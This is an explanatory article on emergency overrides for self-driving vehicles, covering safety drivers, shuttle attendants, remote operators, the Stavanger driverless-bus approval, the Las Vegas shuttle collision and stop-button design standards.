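# Emergency overrides in self-driving vehicles: stop buttons, onboard attendants and when they are adequate

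## What is an emergency override, and who can use one?

An emergency override is any way for a person to stop a self-driving vehicle or take control from its driving system, the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without continuous human input. It can be an ordinary brake pedal, a button on the wall of a shuttle bus, or a command sent from an office in another city. Many authorities have allowed self-driving buses, shuttles and taxis onto public roads only if someone could use an emergency override.

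In 2018, Norway's transport ministry approved a route for the country's first self-driving bus, between Stavanger and the Forus office complex in Sandnes. Norwegian law did not yet allow vehicles without a human driver on local roads, so the local transit company, Kolumbus, had to put an employee on board. *First self-driving bus ready to roll*, published by newsinenglish.no, reports that the employee would be able to "hit the brakes" in a dangerous situation. The transport minister, Ketil Solvik-Olsen, compared the ride to pressing a button in an elevator and trusting it to stop at the right floor. But stopping an elevator is nearly always safe because nothing else can enter its shaft, while a bus shares the street with trucks and cyclists. Its brake helps only if somebody sees the danger coming and stopping is the right response.

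### Who has to watch the road

How useful it is to have an employee who can brake depends on what the vehicle can do on its own. The usual terms for describing this come from the engineering association SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (anywhere a typical human could drive).

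At Level 2 the software steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must watch the road constantly because the software can recognise and respond to only some hazards. At Level 3 the vehicle drives itself, but it may issue a takeover request, a warning that the person must take control, and it relies on that person to respond. At Level 4 the driving system does all of the driving within its operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic it was designed for or is permitted to drive in. Nobody on board has to supervise, and a person in the driver's seat is a passenger. The system must also handle its own breakdowns. When it cannot continue a trip, it must bring the vehicle by itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, which can be on the shoulder or in the lane.

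The Level 4 definition depends heavily on operating conditions. SAE International counts airport people movers as Level 4 vehicles, and those have run for decades on enclosed courses behind physical barriers. The minister's comparison to an elevator is fair for them, but a bus on an open street can also be Level 4, and its driving task is much harder.

A Level 4 vehicle under test still needs a safety driver, a trained person in the driving seat with pedals and a steering wheel, who watches and takes over if needed. The safety driver is there because the engineers have not yet shown that the vehicle performs as intended. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, according to what they intend the finished product to do, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests can verify it. A Level 4 prototype therefore stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises the entire drive.

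A second reason is that a driving system can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition only if it detects that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the system acts wrongly or fails to act and gives no warning, so its safety routine may never start. During testing, the person in the seat is the main protection against such failures. SAE International treats this as a skilled job and has published training guidance for it in *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*.

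A Level 2 driver and the safety driver of a Level 4 prototype do much the same work from minute to minute, but the safety driver is meant to be temporary. Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas in March 2026 with a human behind the wheel, and the companies removed the safety drivers in December, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

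Tesla at first used safety monitors in its robotaxis. These were employees who usually sat in the front passenger seat and had stop commands but no driving controls within reach. In 2025 Tesla moved them into the driver's seat. The stated reason was that the cars had begun to use highways, but Jalopnik's *Tesla's Robotaxi Tech Is So Revolutionary* also pointed to a new Texas law that required driverless vehicles to qualify as Level 4 or 5. With a person in the driver's seat, the car could operate as a Level 2 vehicle with a legal driver. Employees in that seat could steer and brake, which made them safety drivers, whatever Tesla called them. By early 2026 the company was testing rides in Austin with no employee in the car, though a second car appeared to follow at least one of them, according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*.

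### What each control can do

Many self-driving shuttle buses have no driver's seat. Instead of a driver, they carry an attendant, an employee who can press a stop button or use a handheld controller. A stop button is a physical or on-screen control that commands the vehicle to stop but does not let the user steer.

*Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), an accident investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes both devices in detail. The shuttle, a Navya Arma, had no steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. Two stop buttons on the wall opposite the doors shut off the motor, applied the brakes and turned on the hazard lights. The attendant could use the handheld controller to steer, brake, sound the horn, signal, and open or close the doors. Attendants routinely used it to load the shuttle onto a tow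 truck or to drive around an obstacle.

A remote operator is a person outside the vehicle who uses a data link to advise it, authorise its actions or drive it. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven US companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) and reported that these workers give guidance or approval when the driving system has low confidence in how to proceed, and generally do not control steering, braking or acceleration. Tesla told the senator that its remote operators can also drive a car, at up to 10 mph.

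| Override | Who uses it | Brake? | Steer? | Sound the horn? | Move the vehicle away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals and steering wheel | Safety driver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wall-mounted stop button | Attendant | Yes | No | No | No |
| Handheld controller | Attendant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On-screen stop command | Safety monitor | Yes, through the driving system | No | No | Only if the driving system pulls over as it stops |
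| Passenger stop button or lever | Passenger | Yes, through the driving system | No | No | Only if the driving system pulls over as it stops |
| Remote command (advice) | Remote operator | Not usually | No | No | Indirectly, by approving or suggesting a path |
| Remote command (driving) | Remote operator | Yes | Yes | Depends on the vehicle | Yes, usually at low speed |

A "yes" in the table includes systems that may delay the override. A Level 2 system must hand over immediately when the driver asks, but SAE International allows a Level 4 driving system to delay, for example in the middle of a tight curve or in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage. A passenger who can reach the steering wheel may also be unable to use it. BGR describes a reported software lockout in Tesla's driverless cars that prevents a passenger from steering by pulling at the wheel.

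Remote driving is limited by the delay on the data link. Navya could have driven the Las Vegas shuttle from its control centre in Lyon but never did, because the network delay would have made that unsafe. The companies that gave Markey's office averages reported one-way delays of 100 to about 300 milliseconds. The office cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice.

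### Rescue, recovery and passenger care

People who argue over whether a vehicle needs a human on board often have different jobs in mind: catching a dangerous error within seconds, freeing a vehicle that has stopped and cannot get going again, or looking after the passengers. These jobs are easy to confuse because the same attendant usually does all three on a shuttle.

*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-week pilot in Detroit that carried about 1,500 older and disabled passengers between two residential communities and a medical centre, with an attendant on every trip. Some of the attendants' work was strictly rescue, such as when the shuttle swerved by nearly 45 degrees after a planning fault and almost threw the attendant out of the seat. As the weeks went by, attendants also learned where trouble tended to occur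 and took manual control before it did.

Much of the attendant's remaining work was getting the shuttle moving again after it stopped. The shuttle could not drive around a parked car or a work zone, so it waited until somebody removed the obstacle or the attendant steered past. It treated steam from manholes as a solid object and braked, sometimes repeatedly. At some intersections it stopped safely but could not judge the cross traffic, so the attendant had to decide when it should start again. None of this required fast reactions, but the attendant had to judge correctly that the way was clear.

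Some passengers also needed the attendant for help unrelated to driving. The manufacturer supplied a ramp and hooks for securing wheelchairs, but passengers found the hooks hard to use on their own, particularly the ones behind them. Zhong and colleagues report that having the attendant there was essential for older and disabled riders.

The distinction matters most when a company takes its employee out of the vehicle. Passenger care can move to a screen or a phone line, at least for riders who need no physical help. Motional's driverless passengers in Las Vegas, for example, reach human staff through the Uber app or a display in the car. Recovery can often move to a remote operator. Rescue within seconds is much harder to provide remotely. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote operators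 on duty worldwide for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for roughly 43 vehicles. Even if only half the fleet were on the road, each operator would have more than twenty cars, too many to watch closely enough to catch a sudden mistake in one of them. These operators respond when a vehicle sends a request for help, and a vehicle that doesn't detect its own failure won't send one.

Recovery still deserves attention, because stopped vehicles cause problems too. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a system malfunction left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road in Wuhan, China. But a company's skill at restarting stranded cars doesn't show that anyone could have prevented a collision. Outsiders have little information about either recovery or collision prevention. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote operators step in, and a single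 total would be hard to interpret unless it was broken down into urgent and routine interventions.

### The chain behind a successful rescue

A person can prevent an accident that the driving system is about to cause or fail to avoid only if five conditions are met in order.

1. **The person is watching.** The usual threat is automation complacency, reduced monitoring of an automated system, typically because it rarely fails.
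2. **The person notices the fault.** A takeover request helps a great deal. A silent failure gives no such help. In Detroit the shuttle braked for a fallen traffic cone, then apparently lost it in a blind spot, moved off again and crushed it.
3. **There is time to act.** Response time runs from the moment when a person could first notice the hazard or fault until that person acts on the controls. The vehicle then needs further time to slow down or turn.
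4. **The person can reach a control that works.** The Detroit attendants sat on a backup seat without a backrest, with the status screen above their heads and the restart button in an awkward place.
5. **The action removes the danger.** According to Markey's office, an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. A human had stepped in, and the input was wrong.

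If each of the five links holds 95 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones have held, the chances multiply and the whole chain holds 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77 percent. Nearly one rescue in four then fails, although no single link looks weak. These numbers are only an illustration, and the real ones will vary with the kind of fault. That is why Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, hold that the safety argument for a road test must consider together the failures to expect and how effective human supervisors are in practice against them.

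The Las Vegas collision shows that a stop button can work without preventing a crash. In November 2017, on the shuttle's first day of carrying passengers, a delivery truck was backing across its path into an alley. The attendant saw the truck and pressed a stop button, but the shuttle was already braking by itself and was about to come to rest, about three metres from the truck. The truck kept moving, and eleven seconds later its front tire hit the shuttle, causing minor damage and no injuries. A horn might have alerted the driver, but it was on the handheld controller, which was in a storage compartment at one end of the cabin, so the attendant and passengers waved instead.

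The NTSB named the truck driver's actions and expectations as the probable cause, and listed as a contributing factor that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Keolis, the company operating the shuttle, then told its attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available, which put the horn within reach. It is less certain that an attendant could also have switched to manual mode and driven clear in eleven seconds. The attendant on this shuttle had considered it, but told investigators that there was very little time and that manual mode was not intended for emergencies.

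## What did Stavanger require, and what changed by 2026?

In 2018 the self-driving bus near Stavanger was a six-passenger shuttle that moved no faster than a runner and carried an employee who could stop it. In April 2026 the Norwegian Public Roads Administration allowed a 52-person bus to run in city traffic with nobody in the driver's seat. The driving system had improved a great deal. The human's job had changed too, but press accounts of it are vague and sometimes contradict each other.

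### The Forus shuttle

Kolumbus first ran its shuttle, an EasyMile EZ10, in a closed area at Forus. It moved the shuttle onto a public road on 12 June 2018, after Norway's law on testing self-driving vehicles took effect. According to Kolumbus' *Autonomous future* (2018), the shuttle ran between the Tvedt shopping centre and the workplaces along Kanalsletta until December.

The transport ministry's licence required a Kolumbus employee to be on board and ready to intervene in a dangerous situation, according to ITS International's *Kolumbus to operate autonomous bus service in Norway* (2018), which cites the technology site ZDNet. The ministry also limited the bus to 12 km/h and six passengers. "Ready to intervene" is a loose requirement. The newsinenglish.no report mentions only the brakes, and neither report mentions a time limit for reacting or a duty to steer.

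In practice the attendant had more than a brake. Jenssen and Moen (2020), in *Trafikksikkerhet for automatiserte kjøretøy*, studied the Forus shuttle and four other Norwegian pilots for the research institute SINTEF. They describe an operator who monitored the vehicle and took control when necessary, using a joystick for manual driving. At Forus the shuttle covered 5,000 km on a 1.2 km line and carried 6,000 passengers, with these stops and takeovers:

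| Event | Who or what triggered it | Times in 5,000 km | Average distance between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop for an obstacle | The shuttle's laser sensors | 199 | 25 km |
| Red stop button on the wall | Attendant | 8 | 625 km |
| Soft stop, a brake button on the attendant's screen | Attendant | 378 | 13 km |
| Switch between automated and manual driving | Attendant | 104 | 48 km |

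Attendants used one of their controls about once every ten kilometres, but almost never the red button. The eight presses may overstate the number of emergencies, because attendants also pressed that button when they left the vehicle. At Fornebu, near Oslo, attendants pressed it about ten times as often per kilometre, although Jenssen and Moen considered that route the simplest of those they compared. The number of presses is therefore a poor measure of danger. The soft stops, which attendants used for other traffic, are just as hard to interpret, because the total does not separate stops that prevented a collision from stops made as a courtesy to a passing car.

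The attendant also did some of the ordinary driving. In all five pilots, the shuttles used a "half-manual" mode at junctions where they had to give way and in other difficult spots. Jenssen and Moen concluded that the shuttles could not have completed their routes without an operator on board. They add that the manufacturers were relying on the operator to make up for gaps in safety-critical functions. Without its employee, the Forus shuttle in 2018 would have had no backup and could not have completed its route.

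Jenssen and Moen found no accidents or serious incidents at Forus. That is a good result for a first trial, but 5,000 km is a very short distance for judging traffic safety. If accidents occur at random, 5,000 km without one is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of about one every 1,700 km. The shuttle also ran with attendants, so the trial doesn't show how it would have done without them.

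Another pilot ran near the centre of Stavanger between 2020 and 2022, according to a timeline by Kolumbus' business developer, Espen Strand Henriksen, in *Grønn, delt og sømløs mobilitet*. By then, Jenssen and Moen had found automated vehicles poor at merging and judging who should give way, and unable to negotiate with other road users or make room for emergency vehicles. They had suggested that, for a transitional period, it could make sense to take the operator out of the vehicle and set up a control room to monitor it and drive it remotely if necessary. Stavanger later did something similar with a much bigger and faster bus.

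### A full-size bus with a safety driver

That bus was the Karsan e-ATAK, a Turkish electric bus with driving software from Adastec. It is 8.3 metres long and carries up to 52 passengers. Kolumbus says it started on 10 May 2022, on a route between the city centre and the concert house. Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed* dates the first passenger service to June. According to Interreg Europe, Vy, Norway's national rail and bus operator, provided the bus and its onboard staff, and the Norwegian company Applied Autonomy monitored the bus remotely.

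The first route was 2.6 km long and had several stops, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings. The operators then raised the speed to as much as 40 km/h and added harder stretches of road, according to IAA Transportation's *Unsupervised Autonomous Scheduled Bus* (2026). From 2023 the bus also handled traffic lights and a tunnel of about 800 metres. In the tunnel it finds its position with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and odometry, which tracks how far the vehicle has travelled.

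A safety driver sat at the wheel throughout this period, with better controls than the Forus attendant but a harder job. The driver had to judge whether stopping was the right response, because a bus that halts in a tunnel may have traffic close behind it, while a shuttle that halts in an office park mostly causes delay.

### What "99% autonomous" measures

According to Computer Weekly's *Norway's autonomous bus moves into the fast lane*, the Stavanger bus was about 85 percent autonomous in 2022 and later reached 99 percent. The safety driver "had to intervene in some situations" at 85 percent, but at 99 percent stepped in only when necessary, such as for an unexpected obstacle or a badly parked vehicle.

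The percentages evidently describe how much of the driving the system did without help, but Computer Weekly does not give the unit. If it is distance, the safety driver's share of a 2.6 km trip fell from 390 metres to 26, but the driver might still have had to step in on every trip. If it is trips, 99 out of 100 had no intervention, which is a much stronger result.

The Kongsberg pilot, which also used EZ10 shuttles, improved on one measure of manual driving but not on another. Jenssen and Moen found that operators switched to manual driving about half as often per kilometre in the second phase as in the first. But the share of the distance they drove manually was about the same at the end of the trial as at the beginning, apart from some early days and a rise in winter.

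None of these units measures danger. Suppose a safety driver spends twenty seconds steering around a parked van from a standstill, and later spends three seconds braking for a pedestrian the driving system has not detected. Measured by time, steering around the van counts almost seven times as much as braking. But without a safety driver, the van would only delay the bus, while the pedestrian could be killed.

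Even a far higher percentage would not rule out the second case. A bus that is 99.99 percent autonomous by time still leaves 3.6 seconds of human driving in every ten hours of service, which is enough for one emergency stop. Routine interventions take up most of the human driving time, so engineers can raise the percentage quickly by teaching the bus to pass parked cars, without affecting the rare failures that could kill someone.

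The percentage can also rise because the safety driver has stopped paying attention, since it counts only the takeovers that happened and leaves out those that should have happened. A cautious driver who brakes unnecessarily lowers the percentage and makes the bus look less capable than it is. To judge whether the bus could run without its driver, an outsider would need a list of the takeovers and an estimate of what would have happened in each if nobody had acted.

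Besides citing the percentage, Henriksen told Computer Weekly that the bus would be able to run without human intervention "with the right data and testing". The bus's fixed route also counts in the project's favour, because the engineers can study every crossing on it, whereas a robotaxi has to cope with a whole city. But people on the route are still unpredictable, and Computer Weekly lists cyclists and e-scooters among the remaining difficulties.

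### The April 2026 approval

Awan (2026) reported on 16 April in *Norway launches autonomous bus operations without safety driver* that the Public Roads Administration had permitted Vy and Kolumbus to run the e-ATAK on regular public routes with no safety driver behind the wheel. Sustainable Bus' *Norwegian authority approves driverless Karsan e-Atak operation without safety driver* reports the same decision, drawing on a press note from Applied Autonomy.

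Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) calls this an upgrade to Level 4, but a bus designed for Level 4 already counts as Level 4 even with a safety driver on board. The approval changed who has to be in the driver's seat and did not by itself make the driving system more capable.

Pplware's *Autocarro autónomo transporta pessoas pela primeira vez sem condutor na Noruega*, which relays reporting by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, describes a line from Gausel past Stavanger University Hospital to the University of Stavanger, with departures that suit the hospital's shift changes. According to Urban Transport Magazine, the approval covers only selected sections of the line. It is unclear whether these include the tunnel, which IAA Transportation includes in the driverless bus's route but Pplware does not mention.

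Urban Transport Magazine reports that, for each permit, the authority requires a safety case (a documented argument that the operation is safe enough), a risk assessment and operating procedures for the specific route and vehicle. If something goes wrong, the permit holder must investigate promptly and report to the authority, which then decides whether the trial may continue, according to ITS Norway's *Hendelsesrapportering og tilgang til data* (2022). Press accounts also mention conditions on the control centre and onboard staff, but they disagree on what those conditions are.

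Pplware quotes Gry Johansen of the Public Roads Administration as having no concerns about letting the driver leave the driving seat. Johansen said that in tests the bus reacted to pedestrians at crossings and behaved at least as well as any good driver. Other tests covered its speed and obstacles in its lane, and Johansen described the tests and the risk assessments as positive.

These are sensible things to test, and the authority could also draw on four years of operation with a safety driver. But such tests mainly show that the bus can handle hazards somebody thought of in advance, and a safety driver is most valuable when something unforeseen happens. Johansen's public comments did not include the kilometres driven, the number of takeovers or how serious they were, so outsiders cannot check the comparison with a good driver.

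The authority stood by its decision after a bus of the same model was in a collision in Gothenburg in May. *Norge blir först i Europa med förarlös buss* (Staunstrup, 2026) reports that the authority considered the risks in Stavanger unchanged, although the Swedish authorities withdrew Vy's permit in Gothenburg.

Pplware reported that a bus carried passengers in ordinary traffic in April with nobody at the wheel, and that the public would be able to ride from May if the trial went to plan. The opening seems to have been delayed. On 21 May, Infostart's *Norvégiában már sofőrre sincs szükség ehhez a buszhoz* (2026) still described the service as coming soon. On 22 July, Teknisk Ukeblad expected driverless operation later that month. Karsan had aimed for the third quarter.

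Drones' *Autonomous public transportation*, by contrast, says a driverless bus has carried passengers since April, which may refer only to the first test run. The permission and at least one driverless trip with passengers are well supported, but it is unclear whether regular driverless service for the public then began as planned.

### Who is still on board, and what the control centre decides

IAA Transportation reports that the 2026 permit removed the requirement for an onboard attendant. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that somebody will still ride along to help passengers and deal with unforeseen problems. It oddly describes this person as a representative of the authorities. Staunstrup describes a host who helps passengers and does not drive.

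These accounts can all be true if the authority no longer requires an employee on board and the operator has chosen to keep one for now. Johansen spoke only of the driver leaving the driving seat, which fits either version. The two reports of a host are also weaker evidence than two independent reports would be, because Staunstrup links to the Teknisk Ukeblad article, which is itself a reprint from the Danish magazine Ingeniøren. It is therefore still unclear whether the permit requires a host.

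A host's ability to intervene matters more for safety, but none of the three accounts mentions a stop button for the host, training in when to use one, or an instruction to watch the road. The e-ATAK has a driver's seat, but a host helping a passenger at the back of an eight-metre bus cannot reach the brake pedal in time to prevent a collision. Unless the host has a control within reach and a duty to watch the traffic, the host is there to care for passengers and perhaps to help with recovery after a breakdown.

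According to Teknisk Ukeblad, control centre operators follow the bus live through cameras over a 5G network, help when it sends a request, and must give permission before it changes lanes or overtakes. Staunstrup repeats this. IAA Transportation reports only that the staff can intervene if necessary, while Awan describes monitoring, management and remote help for passengers. Neither contradicts the permission rule, but the detailed account rests on essentially one source.

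If Teknisk Ukeblad describes the rule correctly, an operator can now do much of the work that safety drivers were still doing at "99 percent". The driver used to steer around a badly parked car. Now the bus can wait while an operator looks at the camera picture and approves the manoeuvre. This works well for decisions that can wait, because a slow answer only delays the bus.

It does not help with a silent failure, such as a moving bus that has not detected a pedestrian. To prevent that collision, an operator would have to be watching at that moment and have a command that stops the bus at once. The reports do not establish that the control centre has such a command, or how quickly it would work.

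### The shuttle and the bus compared

The two vehicles also differ in how much room they leave for human error. With a constant braking rate, the distance a vehicle needs to stop is

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t the response time and a the deceleration. Jenssen and Moen class braking at 0.2 g, about 2 metres per second squared, as hard for a shuttle. With that deceleration and a response time of one second, the Forus shuttle at 12 km/h stops in about 6 metres. The e-ATAK at 40 km/h needs about 43 metres. In an emergency both could brake harder, but the braking part of the distance, which grows with the square of the speed, would still be eleven times as long for the bus. Every further second of hesitation adds 3 metres for the shuttle and 11 for the bus.

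| | Forus shuttle, 2018 | e-ATAK with safety driver, from 2022 | e-ATAK under the 2026 approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | At most 6 | Up to 52 | Up to 52 |
| Top speed | 12 km/h | About 40 km/h | About 40 km/h |
| Route | 1.2 km in a business park | 2.6 km in the city at first, later longer and with a tunnel | Selected sections of a line from Gausel to the university |
| Employee on board | Attendant | Safety driver | A host, according to some reports |
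| Who can stop it, and how | Attendant, with a wall button, a screen button or a joystick | Safety driver, with the brake pedal | Control centre staff "can intervene", by unstated means; the host's controls are unknown |
| Who can steer it | Attendant, with the joystick | Safety driver, with the steering wheel | Nobody on board has this task |
| Stopping distance with a one-second response | About 6 m | About 43 m | About 43 m, if anyone can respond that fast |

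In 2018 much of the shuttle's safety came from its low speed. It stopped automatically when a new object entered the zone closest to it, and an attendant who noticed a problem late could often still stop it within a few metres. By 2026 the speed had more than tripled and there was no longer anyone in the driver's seat to use the pedals. Safety in a sudden hazard now depends almost entirely on the driving system.

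How much the control centre can add will also depend on the number of buses. In June 2026, Urban Transport Magazine still described the project as a single vehicle that had yet to grow into a fleet, and an operator with one bus can at least try to watch it constantly. But Olav Madland, the head of Applied Autonomy, told Awan that the software lets one remote operator oversee several vehicles, and presented this as the way to save money and keep routes running despite a shortage of drivers. Using it that way would move Stavanger closer to Waymo's position, with more vehicles per operator than anyone can watch closely.

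## What happens when the stop button is pressed?

Pressing an emergency stop button on the wall of the Navya Arma, the shuttle in the Las Vegas collision, cut the motor and applied three types of brakes, according to the NTSB. Press accounts of the Stavanger bus do not describe its emergency stop.

Turning off the motor would not have been enough, because a vehicle without power keeps rolling. At the Arma's top permitted speed of 25 km/h, the shuttle would coast for about 160 metres on a level road if only rolling resistance slowed it, at about 0.15 metres per second squared. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would stop it in about 12 metres. But if the motor stayed on, the brakes would have to work against it if a faulty computer kept driving it. The NTSB does not name the three types of brakes, but with several, the shuttle can still stop if one fails.

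The handheld controller had a different emergency brake. An attendant driving manually had to keep a control button pressed, and letting go applied the brake. Industrial robots can have a similar control, which OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, calls an enabling device. The robot can move only while somebody actively holds the device. The American robot standard that OSHA cites also requires the robot to stop if the person squeezes the device hard, since a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it.

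A button that brakes when released protects people only while somebody is holding it. In Las Vegas the controller was in a storage compartment while the shuttle drove itself, so an attendant who fainted during an automated trip would not have triggered the brake.

### Cutting the power or braking first

Engineers have to decide whether an emergency stop should remove power at once or first use that power to slow the machine down. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories, which the robot manufacturer Universal Robots summarises in *Stop Categories*:

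| Category | What happens to the power | How the machine stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Without further control by its drives |
| 1 | Kept on during the stop, then cut | In a controlled way |
| 2 | Kept on during and after the stop | In a controlled way |

According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, only categories 0 and 1 are suitable for an emergency stop. A category 0 stop does not rely on the drives or their controller working properly after the button is pressed. Category 1 allows smoother braking and can keep the machine on a chosen path, but the parts that control the stop must still work.

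*Autonomous Electric Race Car Design* (Funk, Alatur and colleagues, 2017) describes a small electric car at ETH Zurich with two kinds of emergency stop. When the computer triggered emergency braking, it kept steering, which the team judged safer in most cases than driving straight on or steering at random. A separate button next to the driver's seat physically cut power to all the actuators, apparently including the electric motor that pulled the brake pedal, so someone then had to brake by foot. This was acceptable because someone was always in the driver's seat. A shuttle without pedals needs a button that also applies the brakes.

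A prototype at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology can make a planned stop without electrical power. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (2024) describes a Volkswagen Golf with an added hydraulic system. In each planning cycle, a computer calculates how hard the car should brake if its electronics fail before the next cycle, and presets that value. If they do fail, a valve releases hydraulic pressure to the brakes at the preset strength. A moderate force holds the steering wheel at its current angle, so the car follows a predictable arc, but a human driver can still turn the wheel. The plan is very recent when the car needs it, but the car cannot adapt it to later events.

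Like a category 0 stop, the Arma's button turned the motor off, but it cannot have disconnected the whole vehicle, because the hazard lights still had to flash. The sensor manufacturer Leuze draws the same distinction in *E-Stop*, where an emergency stop ends dangerous movement and an emergency switch-off cuts the flow of energy. Passengers on a stopped shuttle may still need working doors, lights and an intercom.

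Many designs also use brakes that engage when they lose power. *OpenPodcar2* (Soni, Waltham and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobility scooter converted into a self-driving research vehicle that can carry a person at up to 15 km/h. Its motor has an electromagnetic brake that engages when no current reaches it, so a cut cable has the same result as a deliberate stop.

Losing power is not safe in every design. *OpenPodcar* (2022) describes the vehicle's predecessor, which kept the scooter's original speed controller. In that type, a particular non-zero voltage means "stand still" and zero volts means "fast reverse", so a lost signal could send the vehicle backwards unless other electronics prevented it. The builders added several layers of protection, including a relay that supplied power only while a person held down a handle. Soni and colleagues replaced the controller.

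### Why the button must not depend on the computer

Someone may press the button because the driving computer has failed. If the button only sends that computer a message, the same fault can keep the vehicle moving and disable the button.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driving computer freezes once in 10,000 hours and a separately wired stop button fails once in 1,000 presses. If the two faults are independent, the computer and button fail together about once in 10 million hours. If the button's signal passes through the computer, every freeze also disables the button, so they fail together once in 10,000 hours. In this example, separate wiring makes a joint failure a thousand times rarer.

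A software stop can still help when the driving system has failed to detect a cyclist, because the system can usually still brake on command. Many dangerous silent failures are perception failures like this one. But an attendant who sees the shuttle heading for a cyclist cannot tell whether the computer has misread the scene or stopped working, so the button has to work in both cases. The on-screen commands that robotaxi passengers and safety monitors use go through the driving system, so they are less reliable than a hardwired button if the computer has stopped working.

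Research vehicles often have both a software stop and an independent system that cuts the drive. On OpenPodcar2, a person holds a trigger during all operation, including automated driving. Releasing it cuts power to the drive motor through a relay, without involving the driving software or the control board's firmware. A separate software stop allows a gentler shutdown when the low-level electronics still work. The 69 kg test vehicle in *ZeloS* (Bohn, Siebenrock and colleagues, 2025) has a watchdog, a program that stops it when a drive unit reports an error or an expected message does not arrive. An independent system removes the drive torque when somebody uses a switch on the vehicle or a certified wireless stop.

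The robot car in *AutoRally* (2018) has only part of this protection. Its stop buttons send wireless messages, and software then disables automated motion. The paper acknowledges that this is not a true emergency stop, because it does not disconnect the actuators from power. The equipment needed to do that would have been too big and expensive for the vehicle and would have used too much power. This compromise may be reasonable for a car the size of a large toy, but it would not be for a bus.

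A watchdog can react much faster than a person. *Autonomous Formula Racecar* (2020) describes a backup controller that checks for an electrical pulse from the main control unit 50 times a second, so it could detect a missing pulse within about 20 milliseconds. If the pulse stops, the backup operates the emergency brake, which has its own power supply. But a computer can keep sending pulses while it steers towards a pedestrian, so a person is still needed to step in when a working computer makes a bad decision.

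The vehicle should also stop if the button's wiring fails. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), the current standard for the button, describes contacts that are closed while the machine runs and open when somebody presses the button. If the circuit treats a loss of current as the stop signal, a broken wire also stops the machine. The button must separate the contacts through rigid parts, not a spring, so that a firm push can force apart contacts that have stuck together.

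### Starting again after a stop

An emergency stop should last until a person decides to end it. The IEC standard requires the button to latch (stay in) until somebody releases it by a separate action, such as twisting or pulling. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), also known as ISO 13850, is the general standard for emergency stops and applies the same principle to the whole machine. No start command may work until a person has reset the stop, and the reset itself must not start the machine. According to a summary of the standard, the instructions must also tell people to inspect the machine before resetting the stop.

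A latched stop keeps a shuttle in place while somebody checks under the wheels. Without it, the driving system can set off again as soon as its sensors detect a clear road, as the Detroit shuttle did before it crushed the traffic cone. But a latched shuttle that has stopped in a dangerous place cannot leave quickly.

### A supplement to other safeguards

ISO 13850 is a standard for machinery, and the NTSB does not say whether Navya followed it. It is still a useful comparison because factories have used stop buttons for much longer than self-driving shuttles have. The 2015 edition remains current, although ISO began a periodic review in October 2025.

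ISO calls the emergency stop "a complementary protective measure" and says that it must not replace other safeguards. ISO (1996) already described it as a backup, for example in case of failure. On a factory press, a guard keeps the worker's hand out of the machine, and the button is there in case the guard fails. On a shuttle, obstacle detection, a low speed and a simple route serve the same purpose as the guard. The Las Vegas route, for instance, had only right turns, which reduced conflicts with oncoming traffic.

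The Norwegian shuttle manufacturers relied on the operator to cover safety gaps. Under ISO's standard for factories, this would count as using a person with a stop button as a substitute for a safeguard. The approach could be defended in a short trial at 12 km/h, but it is a poor basis for faster vehicles.

ISO also requires that the stop create no additional hazards and that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. Factory engineers can usually meet these requirements because they control what surrounds the machine. Nobody can guarantee this on a public road, because hard braking can injure passengers, a car may be close behind, and the vehicle may stop in somebody else's path. The attendant therefore has to weigh these risks before pressing the button.

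The standard does not apply to machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Being able to stop usually makes a shuttle safer, but sometimes stopping does not help. ISO allows an emergency stop to trigger other actions as well, such as reversing a movement, where these would reduce the harm. The Arma's hazard lights were a minor example of such an action.

### The Las Vegas collision

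On 8 November 2017, a truck hit the Arma shuttle even though its stop button had worked. The NTSB based its sequence of events on Navya's incident report, which investigators checked against onboard camera recordings.

| Moment | Distance from the truck | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 45 m | The shuttle's sensors picked up the truck and tracked it from then on |
| Braking | 30 m | The shuttle began to slow down by itself |
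| Button press | 3.1 m | The attendant pressed a stop button at 0.56 mph (0.9 km/h) |
| Standstill | About 3 m | The attendant and passengers tried to get the truck driver's attention |
| Collision, 11 seconds later | 0 m | The truck's right front tire struck the stationary shuttle |

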